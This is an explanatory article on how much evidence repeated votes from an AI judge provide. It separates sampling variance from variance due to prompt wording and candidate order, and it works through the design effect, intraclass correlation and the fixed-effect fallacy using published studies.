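# Repeated votes from one AI judge: prompt-level variance, sampling variance and how much evidence the votes provide

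## One AI judge asked many times: the parts of a vote

In the method researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", a developer gives a language model an answer and instructions for assessing it. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists the main uses: providing a reward signal for training other models, ranking models on benchmarks, deciding whether software can be released, and flagging policy violations in products already running. A judge costs less than human graders, so a developer can afford to ask it the same question ten or fifty times and count the answers.

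An AI judge either scores a single answer or chooses between two. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested three judges on both tasks. In their simplest benchmark, the judge reads a news article and a short summary and labels the summary consistent or inconsistent with the article. For example, one article describes Migaloo, an all-white humpback whale, swimming up Australia's east coast, but the summary says a whale was captured off the Western Isles, so the right label is "inconsistent". In a second benchmark, the judge rates summaries from 1 to 5 for qualities such as coherence and fluency. In the third, MT-Bench, the judge reads two chatbots' replies to the same questions and names the better chatbot or declares a tie. The answer or pair of answers being judged is the *item*, and the verdict from one call to the judge is a *vote*.

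### Why the same question gets different verdicts

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities. The model then picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens.

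Suppose a judge answers with a single letter, "A" or "B", and its score (logit) for A is higher by d. At temperature T, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). With d = 1, the judge answers A in 73% of calls at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and more than 99% at temperature 0.2. At temperature 0, the software takes the more likely token, so the answer should be A every time. The model's underlying lean toward A is the same at all four temperatures. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict samples hundreds of tokens, and one different word early on can change the rest of the argument and reverse the verdict.

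Measurements show that one judge's repeated answers vary more at higher temperatures. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small test in which one judge scored each of 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores, averaged over items, rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average scores still put the items in nearly the same order at every temperature. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, summarise earlier studies in which a repeated call returned the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

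Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found inconsistent verdicts even at temperature 0, and names request batching and floating-point arithmetic on the provider's servers as possible causes. With some of the newest models, developers can repeat a call but cannot choose how random the repeats will be. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets a non-default temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have set reasoning effort to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra lacks.

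A single vote is therefore unreliable. Qwen 3, the steadiest of the three judges that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. Calling the judge several times and taking the majority helps somewhat. On the summary-labelling task, Qwen 3's accuracy, measured against human labels, was 79.4% for an average single run and 80.6% for the majority of three. The weakest judge, Llama 3.1, went from 59.1% to 61.4%. For all three judges, turning sampling off gave slightly worse results than a single run with sampling on.

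Lail and Markham report a much larger gain from averaging scores. Their judge gave each of four candidate answers a score from 1 to 10, and the answer with the highest score won. With one call per answer, the right answer won in 71.7% of cases, and with the mean of eight calls at temperature 1.0, it won in 81.5%. Some of that gain probably comes from the rule that every tie for first place counted as an error, because averaging the judge's whole-number scores reduced ties from 20.4% of cases to 4.5%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes majority voting as common practice but notes that once voting has averaged out the sampling noise, further votes cannot correct an error that the judge makes consistently.

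### What stays fixed when a call is repeated

It is natural to report ten such calls as a count, such as "9 of 10 votes preferred A". Readers are right, up to a point, to treat this as stronger evidence than one vote for A. How much stronger it is depends on what the ten calls had in common.

Yagubyan defines a judge call by the question, the two candidate answers, the instruction template, and settings that include the model, the temperature and the order of the answers. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adds less visible parts, including the serving system and the parser, which is the code that extracts a verdict from the model's text. The four inputs that matter most for counting votes are the model, the item, the *wording* and, when there are two answers to compare, the *candidate order*. The wording is one of the many ways to phrase the same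 judging instructions, and the candidate order is which answer the judge reads first. One wording combined with one candidate order makes a *setup*.

Repeating a call keeps all four inputs, the temperature and the rest of the configuration the same. Only the random draw of tokens changes, so the repeats provide information about that randomness but not about what the judge would have done with a different wording or with the answers swapped.

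It is easy to blur this. Yagubyan asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average 13.6% of votes went against the majority for their question. The average hides a lopsided distribution, since the median question had only 4% to 6% of such votes while 28% of questions had more than 20%. But Yagubyan also shuffled the candidate order from call to call, so the votes on each question come from two setups, and the 13.6% mixes the effect of order with the effect of sampling. Order may well have mattered: with GPT-4o-mini, the answer in first position won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. (The answers were also deliberately close in quality, which makes disagreement likelier than it would be on everyday items.)

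A smaller experiment in the same study varied the wording of the instructions. Yagubyan wrote a second version with the same meaning, ran 20 votes per wording on ten of the questions, and found that the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. Part of that could be chance, because when the judge is close to 50–50 on a question, the majority of 20 votes can switch sides even if the wording stays the same. Separating the effect of wording from chance requires a measure of how much a count can vary by chance alone.

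### Variance, independence and the naive standard error

Each vote is 1 if it goes to A and 0 otherwise. The *vote rate*, p, is the share of votes A would get if the calls went on forever. Ten calls give an estimate of p, and another ten would give a slightly different one.

The usual measure of such scatter is *variance*, the average squared distance between a quantity and its mean. For a single 0-or-1 vote, the variance is p(1 − p). It is largest, at 0.25, when the judge is equally likely to vote either way, and zero when the judge always votes the same way. The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Its formula includes a square root so that it is in the same units as the estimate.

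Averaging reduces the scatter because votes that happen to fall on one side tend to offset votes that fall on the other. This works fully only if the votes are *independent*, meaning that once p is known, one vote gives no further clue to the next. The variances of independent votes simply add up, so the total of n votes has variance n × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a share divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is

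standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 9 votes out of 10, the estimate of p is 0.9 and its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10), or about 0.095. With 36 votes out of 40, the estimate is still 0.9 and the standard error is about 0.047, so making four times as many calls halves the standard error. The same formula applies to scores from 1 to 10, with the variance of the scores in place of p(1 − p).

The formula is correct for the vote rate of one setup. Separate calls in that setup have no memory of each other, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent draws. The result is less reliable for a broader claim, such as that the judge prefers A however the instructions are phrased, because all ten votes share the effect of one wording and the formula has no term for that effect. It is called the *naive standard error* because it treats the votes as independent evidence about the broader claim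 too.

### Two judges that choose A half the time

Feng and colleagues illustrate the gap with two imaginary judges that each choose candidate A half the time, averaged over all the wordings a developer might have used. The coin-flip judge has an even chance of returning A or B on every call, whatever the wording. The wording-bound judge always returns the same verdict for a given wording, but half of the wordings produce A and half produce B.

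Suppose a developer picks one wording and collects ten votes. The coin-flip judge will return about 5 of 10, with a naive standard error of about 0.16, and the developer will correctly conclude that it has no steady preference. It would return a unanimous ten only about once in 500 attempts. The wording-bound judge will return 10 of 10 or 0 of 10. The estimated p is then 1 or 0, so p(1 − p) and the naive standard error are both zero. That implies perfect certainty, yet another wording would have had an even chance of producing the opposite result. A thousand more votes under the same wording would not reveal the problem, because they would all agree.

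Spreading the votes out helps, although one vote per wording is still not enough to identify the judge:

| How the developer spends ten votes | Coin-flip judge | Wording-bound judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ten votes under one wording | About 5 of 10 for A | 10 of 10 or 0 of 10 for A |
| One vote under each of ten wordings | About 5 of 10 for A | About 5 of 10 for A |
| Two votes under each of five wordings | The two votes disagree about half the time | The two votes never disagree |

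Collecting one vote per wording correctly estimates the average for both judges, an even split, but can't tell the judges apart. That takes repeated votes within several wordings. The variance of a single vote, taken over all wordings, is 0.25 for both judges. For the coin-flip judge, all of it is *sampling variance*, which is variation between votes in the same setup, while for the wording-bound judge, all of it is *prompt-level variance*, which is variation in the vote rate from one setup to another. Candidate order can also produce prompt-level variance. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first is consistent within either order, but swapping the answers reverses its verdict.

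Real judges fall somewhere between the two extremes. Feng and colleagues measured several and found that random variation between calls accounted for most of the disagreement in some, while candidate order was the largest source in others. A count of 9 votes out of 10 is most likely to mislead when the judge is in the middle. For example, a judge might vote for A 90% of the time under half of the wordings and 10% of the time under the rest. Its average over wordings is again one half, and its variance of 0.25 splits into 0.09 from sampling and 0.16 from the wording. A developer who happens to pick a wording that favours A will typically see 9 votes out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.9 with a naive standard error of 0.095. The average over wordings is more than four standard errors away. With 100 votes under the same wording, the count would be about 90 and the naive standard error would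 be 0.03, so the average over wordings would be more than thirteen standard errors away.

The ten votes don't look wrong, because mild disagreement such as a 9–1 split is expected in a random sample. Statisticians describe the information lost to shared causes with the design effect, the factor by which those causes multiply the variance of an average. The loss can be severe for AI judges. For judges that accept or reject answers, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten repeated ratings of an item are worth between one and two independent ratings.

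## Deciding what the votes are supposed to show

A developer might object to any such discount because separate calls have no memory of one another. The developer would argue that ten votes are therefore ten independent draws, which is all the naive standard error assumes.

The objection is right about the calls. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested this on a model that solves maths problems, not one that judges answers. They used a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct attempted each of 500 problems 256 times per session, over five sessions. If anything besides the random choice of tokens had linked the attempts within a session, the success rate on a given problem would have drifted between sessions by more than chance allows. It hardly drifted, and they estimated the correlation between attempts at a given problem to be about 0.0007.

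Bay and Yearick then pooled the same attempts across all 500 problems and found a correlation of 0.40 between two attempts at the same problem. When the problem could be any of the 500, a correct attempt is a sign that the problem is easy, which makes another correct attempt more likely.

The same applies to wordings. The judge in the earlier example votes for A 90% of the time under half of the wordings and 10% of the time under the rest. Someone who knows that the wording favours A gives the next vote a 90% chance of going to A, whatever the last vote was. The votes are *conditionally independent*, meaning independent once the setup is known. Someone who doesn't know which kind of wording is in use starts by giving A a 50% chance. After one vote for A, the chance that the wording favours A is 90%, so the chance that the next vote goes to A rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Because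 the first vote changes the probability of the next, the votes are not *marginally independent*, meaning independent across all the setups that the developer might have used.

Both descriptions are true of the same ten votes. Which one matters depends on whether the developer's claim is about one setup or many.

### How much repetition can reduce the error

Suppose the developer picks one setup at random from a set of possible ones and collects R votes in it. Let p be the vote rate in that setup, μ the average vote rate over the whole set, and p̂ the share of the R votes that went to A. The distance between the estimate and the average over setups splits into two parts:

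p̂ − μ = (p̂ − p) + (p − μ).

The part p̂ − p comes from the random choice of tokens, and p − μ comes from having picked this setup and not another. To get the mean-square error, square both sides and average over setups and votes. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(p̂ − p)(p − μ), which averages to zero because the sampling error p̂ − p averages to zero within every setup. The average of (p − μ)² is the prompt-level variance, σ_P². The average of (p̂ − p)² is σ_S²/R, where σ_S² is the sampling variance of a single vote, p(1 − p), averaged over setups. So

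mean-square error = σ_P² + σ_S²/R.

This applies the law of total variance, which splits a quantity's variance into the variance within groups and the variance between the groups' averages. Extra votes shrink σ_S²/R towards zero but do not change σ_P². The effective number of votes is therefore limited whenever σ_P² is above zero, where the effective number is the number of independent votes that would be equally precise.

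The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square error) for two imaginary judges. One is the 90%/10% judge, with a σ_P² of 0.16 and a σ_S² of 0.09. The other varies less between prompts, with rates of 90% or 70%, which gives a σ_P² of 0.01 and a σ_S² of 0.15.

| Votes under one wording | 90%/10% judge: error around this wording's rate | 90%/10% judge: error around the average over wordings | 90%/70% judge: error around this wording's rate | 90%/70% judge: error around the average over wordings |
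|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Repeated votes can help even with the broader claim. With the milder judge, going from one vote to ten cuts the error around the average from 0.40 to 0.16. At 15 votes, the wording and the random choice of tokens contribute equally to the mean-square error, and after that most of the error comes from the wording. With the more changeable judge, after a few votes nearly all the error comes from the wording.

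The derivation assumes that the developer picks the setup at random, but developers write a prompt that seems sensible, or try several and keep the one that agrees best with human graders. A prompt chosen by testing may well be better than its alternatives, and then its own vote rate may be more useful than an average that includes worse prompts. That is a good reason to make the narrower claim, but it doesn't support the broader one, because votes under a single prompt contain no information about what a different prompt would have produced.

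### Three possible targets

The *target* of a confidence claim is the quantity the claim is about. A claim based on repeated votes could have any of three targets, and the developer has to choose one before calculating an interval.

**The vote rate in this exact setup.** A company might run one fixed prompt in production and want to know how often it will flag a particular post. Variation between wordings does not matter because the company will never use another wording, so the naive standard error is correct. The psychology blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* notes more generally that leaving out this kind of variation is "not always an error". Some measures of judge reliability are equally narrow. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024), for example, uses McDonald's omega, a consistency statistic, to compare runs of a judge that differ only in their random draws. A judge can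 have a high omega under one wording even if most other wordings would lead it to a different verdict.

**The vote rate averaged over a stated set of wordings and both candidate orders** is usually what people mean by "the judge prefers A". The formula with σ_P² applies to it whenever all the votes come from one setup. There are only two candidate orders, so a developer can remove that source of uncertainty by using both equally. The number of possible wordings has no natural limit, so the claim has to state which ones it covers. If a developer collects votes under five wordings and makes a claim about only those five, the choice of wordings adds no uncertainty. It does add uncertainty if the claim extends to a sixth.

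The relative size of prompt and sampling variance can depend heavily on which prompts are compared and what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and variation between repeats for 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. Most of the remaining variance came from differences between models. Only four of the ten prompts were minor variations on the basic one. Others gave the model a creative persona or a worked example, and a developer interested only in rephrasing would leave those out. The percentages also don't carry over to judges, because the task was creative writing.

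Repeated votes from one judge may not show which answer is correct. Suppose a judge favours the longer of two answers under every wording and in both orders, but the shorter one is better. The average over setups then points to the wrong answer, and adding votes or wordings will not change that. Bay and Yearick show that voting over repeated attempts at a problem converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Detecting an error that all setups share requires evidence from outside the judge, such as human labels.

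### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have known for decades that it is a mistake to report the rate in one setup as if it were the average over many. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964. An experimenter tests a group of people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs to find out whether people do better at some task with nouns than with verbs. A second experimenter does the same with different words. Both want a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, but each has tested only a small selection.

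The problem arises when a statistical test accounts for differences between people but not between words. If an experimenter happens to choose easy nouns, every participant will tend to do well on them. Recruiting more participants will then make the advantage of nouns look more certain, even though the result reflects that particular list.

Clark named this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. A *fixed effect*, in this usage, is something the researcher treats as constant across everything the conclusion covers, while a *random effect* varies across it. The fallacy is to treat a random effect as fixed. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to measure how much this can raise the rate of false positives. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among words, produced false positives at ten or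 more times the intended rate, which means at least 50% for a test designed to have a 5% rate.

Researchers kept making this mistake after Clark's warning, and not only with words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, describe experiments that measure attitudes by showing participants photographs of particular Black and white people. The researchers want to draw conclusions about attitudes to the groups, but their analyses seldom account for how other photographs might have given different results. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same problem throughout brain-imaging research, where the usual models support conclusions only about the specific images or words a study used.

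With an AI judge, the repeated calls correspond to the participants and the prompt wording corresponds to the words. A developer with only one wording cannot estimate σ_P², whereas Coleman's experimenter had several nouns and could see how much they differed. Assuming that σ_P² is small would be risky. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which applies Clark's argument to a maths benchmark for language models, cites work in which changing the letter case or a separator drastically altered a model's output.

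Haase and colleagues point out the reverse mistake in many studies of prompts, which take one output per prompt and attribute any difference to the prompts, even though random token sampling could have caused it. A developer who collects one vote under each of two wordings and gets A from the first and B from the second has learned very little about the effect of wording.

### Fifty votes on each of 29 questions

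Yagubyan's experiments on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini illustrate how a verdict can be settled for one target and open for another. The flip rate, Yagubyan's term for the share of votes that go against the most common verdict, averaged 13.6% over the 29 questions but reached 56% on one reasoning question. A rate above 50% was possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

Yagubyan next asked how many votes are enough. The method was to draw smaller batches at random from the 50 votes on a question and check how often a batch had the same majority as the full 50:

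| Votes in the batch | Same majority as all 50 votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% |
| 3 | about 90% |
| 11 | about 95% |
| 20 | about 97% |

These are averages over easy and hard questions. On the 15 questions with flip rates of 10% or more, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were too few for 95%. (The paper's abstract gives 15 votes as enough for 95% on such questions, but its detailed results attach that number to 90%.)

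So the majority of 11 votes usually matches the majority of 50 under the same wording, but it is much less informative about other wordings. Yagubyan's second instruction template changed the majority in 5 of 20 cases, two with GPT-4o-mini and three with GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan didn't run a control comparing the majorities of two 20-vote batches under the same template. A rough estimate from the paper's flip rates for each question is that two such batches would disagree in about 7% of cases, so chance alone would account for one or two of the five changes.

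The template probably explains most of the others, but the two templates may differ in more than wording. Yagubyan describes them as semantically equivalent, yet the original is a request for a label alone, while the alternative includes an instruction to think step by step before choosing. That could change how the judge reaches a verdict as well as how it reads the question.

The flip rate also includes the effect of candidate order, which Yagubyan shuffled between calls. The paper doesn't report votes separately for each order, so we can't tell how much of the 13.6% is sampling variance. The advantage of shuffling is that each vote gets its own random order, so the 50 votes are independent draws around the average over both orders, and the naive standard error is correct for that average under the one wording.

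It is also unclear how strongly order affected these judges. Yagubyan interprets GPT-4o-mini's 21 majorities for answer A, out of 29, as a bias towards the first position. But the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and with shuffling these aren't always the same answer. If "A" has the second meaning, the 21 majorities could reflect the judge's preference for its own text, as Yagubyan mentions. The results for individual questions fit this meaning better. Both judges returned B in all 50 votes on one reasoning question and A in all 50 votes on two knowledge questions. A steady preference for one of the answers explains this more easily than a position preference that changed between questions.

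Order could also explain the flips at temperature 0. In that test each judge voted ten times per question, and the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small irregularities in the provider's computing but didn't test this. According to the paper's description, the test repeated the main comparison, so it also shuffled the order. GPT-4.1-mini's flips came from only seven questions, where the flip rate must have averaged about 33%. That is close to the average of about 38% expected over ten shuffled calls from a fully deterministic judge whose verdict depended on order. Order may still not be the cause, since computing irregularities could produce similar splits on questions where the judge was almost evenly split. Ten calls with the order held fixed would have settled whether order caused the flips.

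Yagubyan's other experiment avoids the problem because it has no candidate order. Each judge scored every answer separately, 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10, so these are true repeats of a single setup. The scores for a given answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and this variation made up 44.7% of the total variance in scores. The mean scores of the two competing answers differed by only 0.19 points on average with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, too little for single scores to detect reliably. Averaging 50 scores reduces the standard error to about 0.08 points, which is precise enough to measure an answer's score under that wording.

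The exact percentages deserve little weight because the study used so few questions and only two models, both from one provider and now several generations old. The study also can't show how often the judges were right, because nobody compared their verdicts with human judgments of the same answers. Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question benchmark with one vote per question will contain 13.6 "incorrect outcomes", but "incorrect" here means different from the judge's own majority over 50 votes.

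## Working out how many independent votes a batch is worth

A developer who has ten votes from one wording and wants to make a claim about wordings in general needs to know how much to discount those votes. The discount depends on how strongly two votes from the same wording tend to agree.

If the developer picks one of the 90%/10% judge's two wordings at random and uses it for two calls, both votes go to A with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.41. Two independent votes, each with an even chance of going to A, would both go there with probability 0.25. The difference, 0.16, is the *covariance* of the two votes, which measures how much they tend to fall on the same side of their average. It equals the prompt-level variance, σ_P², because the choice of wording is the only source of variation the two votes share.

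The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is this covariance as a share of the total variance of a single vote:

ρ = σ_P² / (σ_P² + σ_S²).

For this judge, ρ is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. The coin-flip judge has a ρ of 0, and the wording-bound judge has a ρ of 1. The 90%/70% judge has a ρ of 0.01/0.16, or about 0.06. Votes that share a cause, such as the shared wording here, form a *cluster*.

### Adding up the covariances

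The naive standard error adds up only the variances of the votes. For correlated votes, the variance of the total also contains the covariance of every pair, counted twice, because squaring a sum produces two cross terms for each pair. Write σ² for the variance of a single vote. A cluster of m votes then contributes m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ²:

variance of the total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

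Dividing by m² turns the total into an average:

variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor σ²/m is the variance that the mean of m independent votes would have, and the bracketed factor is the design effect. The variance of a sum of ten votes contains ten variance terms and 90 covariance terms, so even a modest ρ can account for most of it. For the 90%/10% judge, the design effect of ten votes is 1 + 9 × 0.64, or 6.76. Multiplying the naive variance of 0.025 by 6.76 gives 0.169. Its square root is 0.41, the same typical error that σ_P² + σ_S²/R gave, because the two formulas are rearrangements of each other.

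The design effect comes from survey research, and Leslie Kish described it in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. Suppose a surveyor wants to know what share of a city's residents support a new bus route. Interviewing five people in each of 100 households takes much less travel than interviewing one person in each of 500. But people who live together have the same street and household income, and often the same opinion, so the fifth interview in a household adds little to the first four. The design effect compares the variance of such a survey with the variance of a survey of the same number of people chosen independently. Repeated calls to an AI judge with the same prompt wording are like interviews in one household.

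In the formula, m is the number of votes per cluster, not the total number of votes. The bus survey has an m of 5, although the surveyor speaks to 500 people. Ten votes spread evenly over five wordings have an m of 2 and a design effect of only 1 + ρ. Clusters are often unequal, for instance because the parser cannot read some verdicts. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, follows Kish in using the average cluster size as an approximation. Anglin then corrects the standard error by multiplying it by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes an interval about 22% wider.

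### The ceiling on repeated votes

Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the effective number of votes. For n votes in one cluster, it is

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ten votes and a ρ of 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.7, or 7.3, and the ten are worth 10/7.3, or 1.37 independent votes. A hundred votes have a design effect of 70.3 and are worth about 1.42. The table compares this with two lower correlations, one of them that of the 90%/70% judge:

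| Votes under one wording | ρ = 0.0625 (90%/70% judge) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.27 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 2.70 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 3.26 | 1.42 |
| No limit | 16.0 | 3.33 | 1.43 |

The last row is 1/ρ, where the effective number levels off. The denominator can be written as (1 − ρ) + nρ. As n grows, nρ becomes much larger than 1 − ρ, so the effective number approaches n/(nρ), or 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick call this limit the correlation ceiling and show that a cluster gets halfway to it after (1 − ρ)/ρ votes. For the 90%/70% judge, that is 15 votes. When ρ is 0.7, a single vote already supplies 70% of the information about the average over wordings that any number of votes under that wording could supply.

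Each further vote is worth less than the one before. The second adds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) of an independent vote. When ρ is 0.7, the second adds 0.18 and the tenth adds 0.006. Well past the halfway point, the value of one more vote is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number already collected, so with ten times as many votes, the next one adds about a hundredth as much.

The formula also works in reverse, for planning. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which concerns people's ratings of AI answers, solves it for the number of judgments needed to match n₀ independent ones:

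votes needed = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ).

With a ρ of 0.1, it takes nine votes from the same cluster to match the precision of five independent votes, and 81 to match nine. No number of votes from the cluster can match ten independent votes, because 1 − n₀ρ reaches zero at n₀ = 10. A developer who needs that much precision has to find more clusters.

The derivation assumes that every pair of votes in a cluster has the same correlation. Bay and Yearick point out that the variance formula still holds when correlations differ, if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. The votes still need no discount if the claim is only about the setup that produced them.

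### Ten votes on each of 250 items

The most direct evidence on how large ρ is for real judges comes from Zhang and Martinez's *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, first posted in October 2025 and since revised. The figures here are from the current version. Zhang and Martinez gave seven open-weight judges, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, items from VerifyBench, a benchmark with human labels. Each item has a reasoning question, a reference answer and a model's response, and the judge decides whether the response agrees with the reference. Simple text matching does this badly, mainly because a response can state the right answer in a different algebraic form.

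The sample had 150 items from the benchmark's balanced split, where half of the responses are correct, and 100 from a harder split, where about a quarter are. Each judge voted ten times on every item under each of three prompts, at temperature 0.7, for a total of 52,500 votes. The first prompt was the benchmark's own, the second also asked the judge to rate the item's difficulty, and the third left out the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself.

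Zhang and Martinez measured ρ by comparing how much the share of "agrees" votes varied between items with how much it would vary if the votes were independent. Suppose a judge votes ten times on each incorrect response, and 10% of all those votes are acceptances. If each vote independently had a 10% chance of acceptance, most responses would get zero, one or two acceptances. If the judge instead accepts one in ten responses on all ten votes and rejects the rest on all ten, the variance between items is ten times as large, so the design effect is 10 and ρ is 1.

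They made this comparison separately for correct and incorrect responses. An accurate judge accepts nearly all correct responses and rejects nearly all incorrect ones, so pooling the two groups would make its votes look highly correlated simply because it is accurate. In the pooled data, the two judges that reason by default seemed to have far more correlated votes than the others, but the gap disappeared once the groups were separated.

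On the balanced split, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the 21 combinations of judge and prompt, so ten votes on an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent votes. Four of the seven judges, under the benchmark's own prompt, show the spread:

| Judge | Design effect of 10 votes | ρ | Worth of 3 votes | Worth of 10 votes | Worth of 20 votes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.53 | 0.503 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
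| Qwen3-32B | 7.46 | 0.717 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.24 | 0.804 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 8.96 | 0.885 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Zhang and Martinez measured only the ten-vote figures. The values for more than ten votes are extrapolations that assume ρ stays the same.

Across all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and split, the median naive standard error was about 2.7 times too small. That implies a design effect of about 7.3 and a ρ of about 0.7, so the worked example above is close to typical. Votes were less correlated in some settings on the harder split, where the ceiling was as high as 3.13.

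Neither a judge's size nor its accuracy predicts its ρ in these results. The two smallest judges have the lowest and highest values in the table, and they were also the least accurate. Their error rates imply that Qwen3-1.7B was right about 78% of the time and gemma-3-1b-it about 55%, compared with 91% to 95% for the other five. A high ρ isn't a defect in itself. A judge that always repeats its verdict has a ρ of 1, and its first vote is as informative as all ten.

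Votes might be correlated because they go wrong together mainly on hard items, so Zhang and Martinez also checked whether the judges' own difficulty ratings could explain the correlation. Adjusting for the ratings removed at most 35% of the excess variance, and less than 15% for four of the six judges with usable data. The ratings were unlikely to explain more, because the judges rated almost every item as easy. One judge put all 250 items in the lowest two of the five difficulty levels.

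The exact values may not carry over to other judges. The items all come from one family of benchmarks and involve one kind of task, and the study includes no proprietary models. Some human labels may also be wrong. If a response is mislabeled as correct, a judge that correctly rejects it ten times out of ten looks consistently mistaken, and each such item raises ρ. But ρ was well above zero in every setting, and label errors would have to be very common to produce values like these on their own.

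### What the cluster is

Applying the 0.7 from Zhang and Martinez's study to a claim about wordings would be a mistake, because the study's clusters are items and the developer's are wordings.

The paper's ρ describes how much a judge's tendency to accept varies between items with the same true label, under a single prompt. It is the right discount to apply to repeated votes when estimating the judge's error rate, which the paper goes on to do with a statistical model. For that purpose, an independent vote means a vote on a different item. On the balanced split, ten votes on one item were always worth less than two independent votes, so one vote on each of two items would give more information about the error rate.

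A judge might accept each incorrect response either 95% or 5% of the time, with half of the responses at each rate, whatever the prompt's wording. Across items, ρ is then 0.2025/0.25, or 0.81, so ten votes on one response are worth about 1.2 independent votes for estimating the judge's overall error rate. Across wordings, ρ is zero, so the same ten votes are worth ten independent votes for estimating that response's average acceptance rate over wordings.

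If a change of wording made a judge more willing to accept every response, its acceptance rate would rise, but the change would not appear as correlation in a ρ measured under either wording alone. If the wording affected only some items, ρ would include its effect, mixed with everything else that makes those items different.

A side result suggests that the two quantities are separate. Zhang and Martinez counted how often an item's total of "agrees" votes changed by more than two when they added the difficulty question to the prompt. This happened on 1.2% and 2.0% of items for the two largest judges, and on 22.1% and 20.8% for the two smallest. The two smallest judges have similar rates even though one has the highest ρ in the table and the other has the lowest. The comparison is rough because totals out of ten move by chance when a judge is undecided, and gemma-3-1b-it produced unreadable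 output in 23% of its calls, which could also have shifted its totals. Adding the question also gives the judge a new task rather than rephrasing the old one.

### When a high ρ is good news

Reliability studies often report an intraclass correlation and treat a high value as a success. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), which studies AI agents attempting the same tasks several times, labels a value of 0.75 or more "good reliability". By that standard, four of Zhang and Martinez's seven judges would count as good under the benchmark's own prompt, but ten votes from any one of them are worth less than 1.25 independent votes.

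The two uses are consistent because they have different purposes. A reliability study measures how well scores distinguish between items, so a researcher hopes to see a high share of variance between answers. For example, if one answer consistently scores 9 and another consistently scores 6, the scores separate the two well. In a design effect calculation, the same differences mean that repeated votes on one item can't substitute for votes on others.

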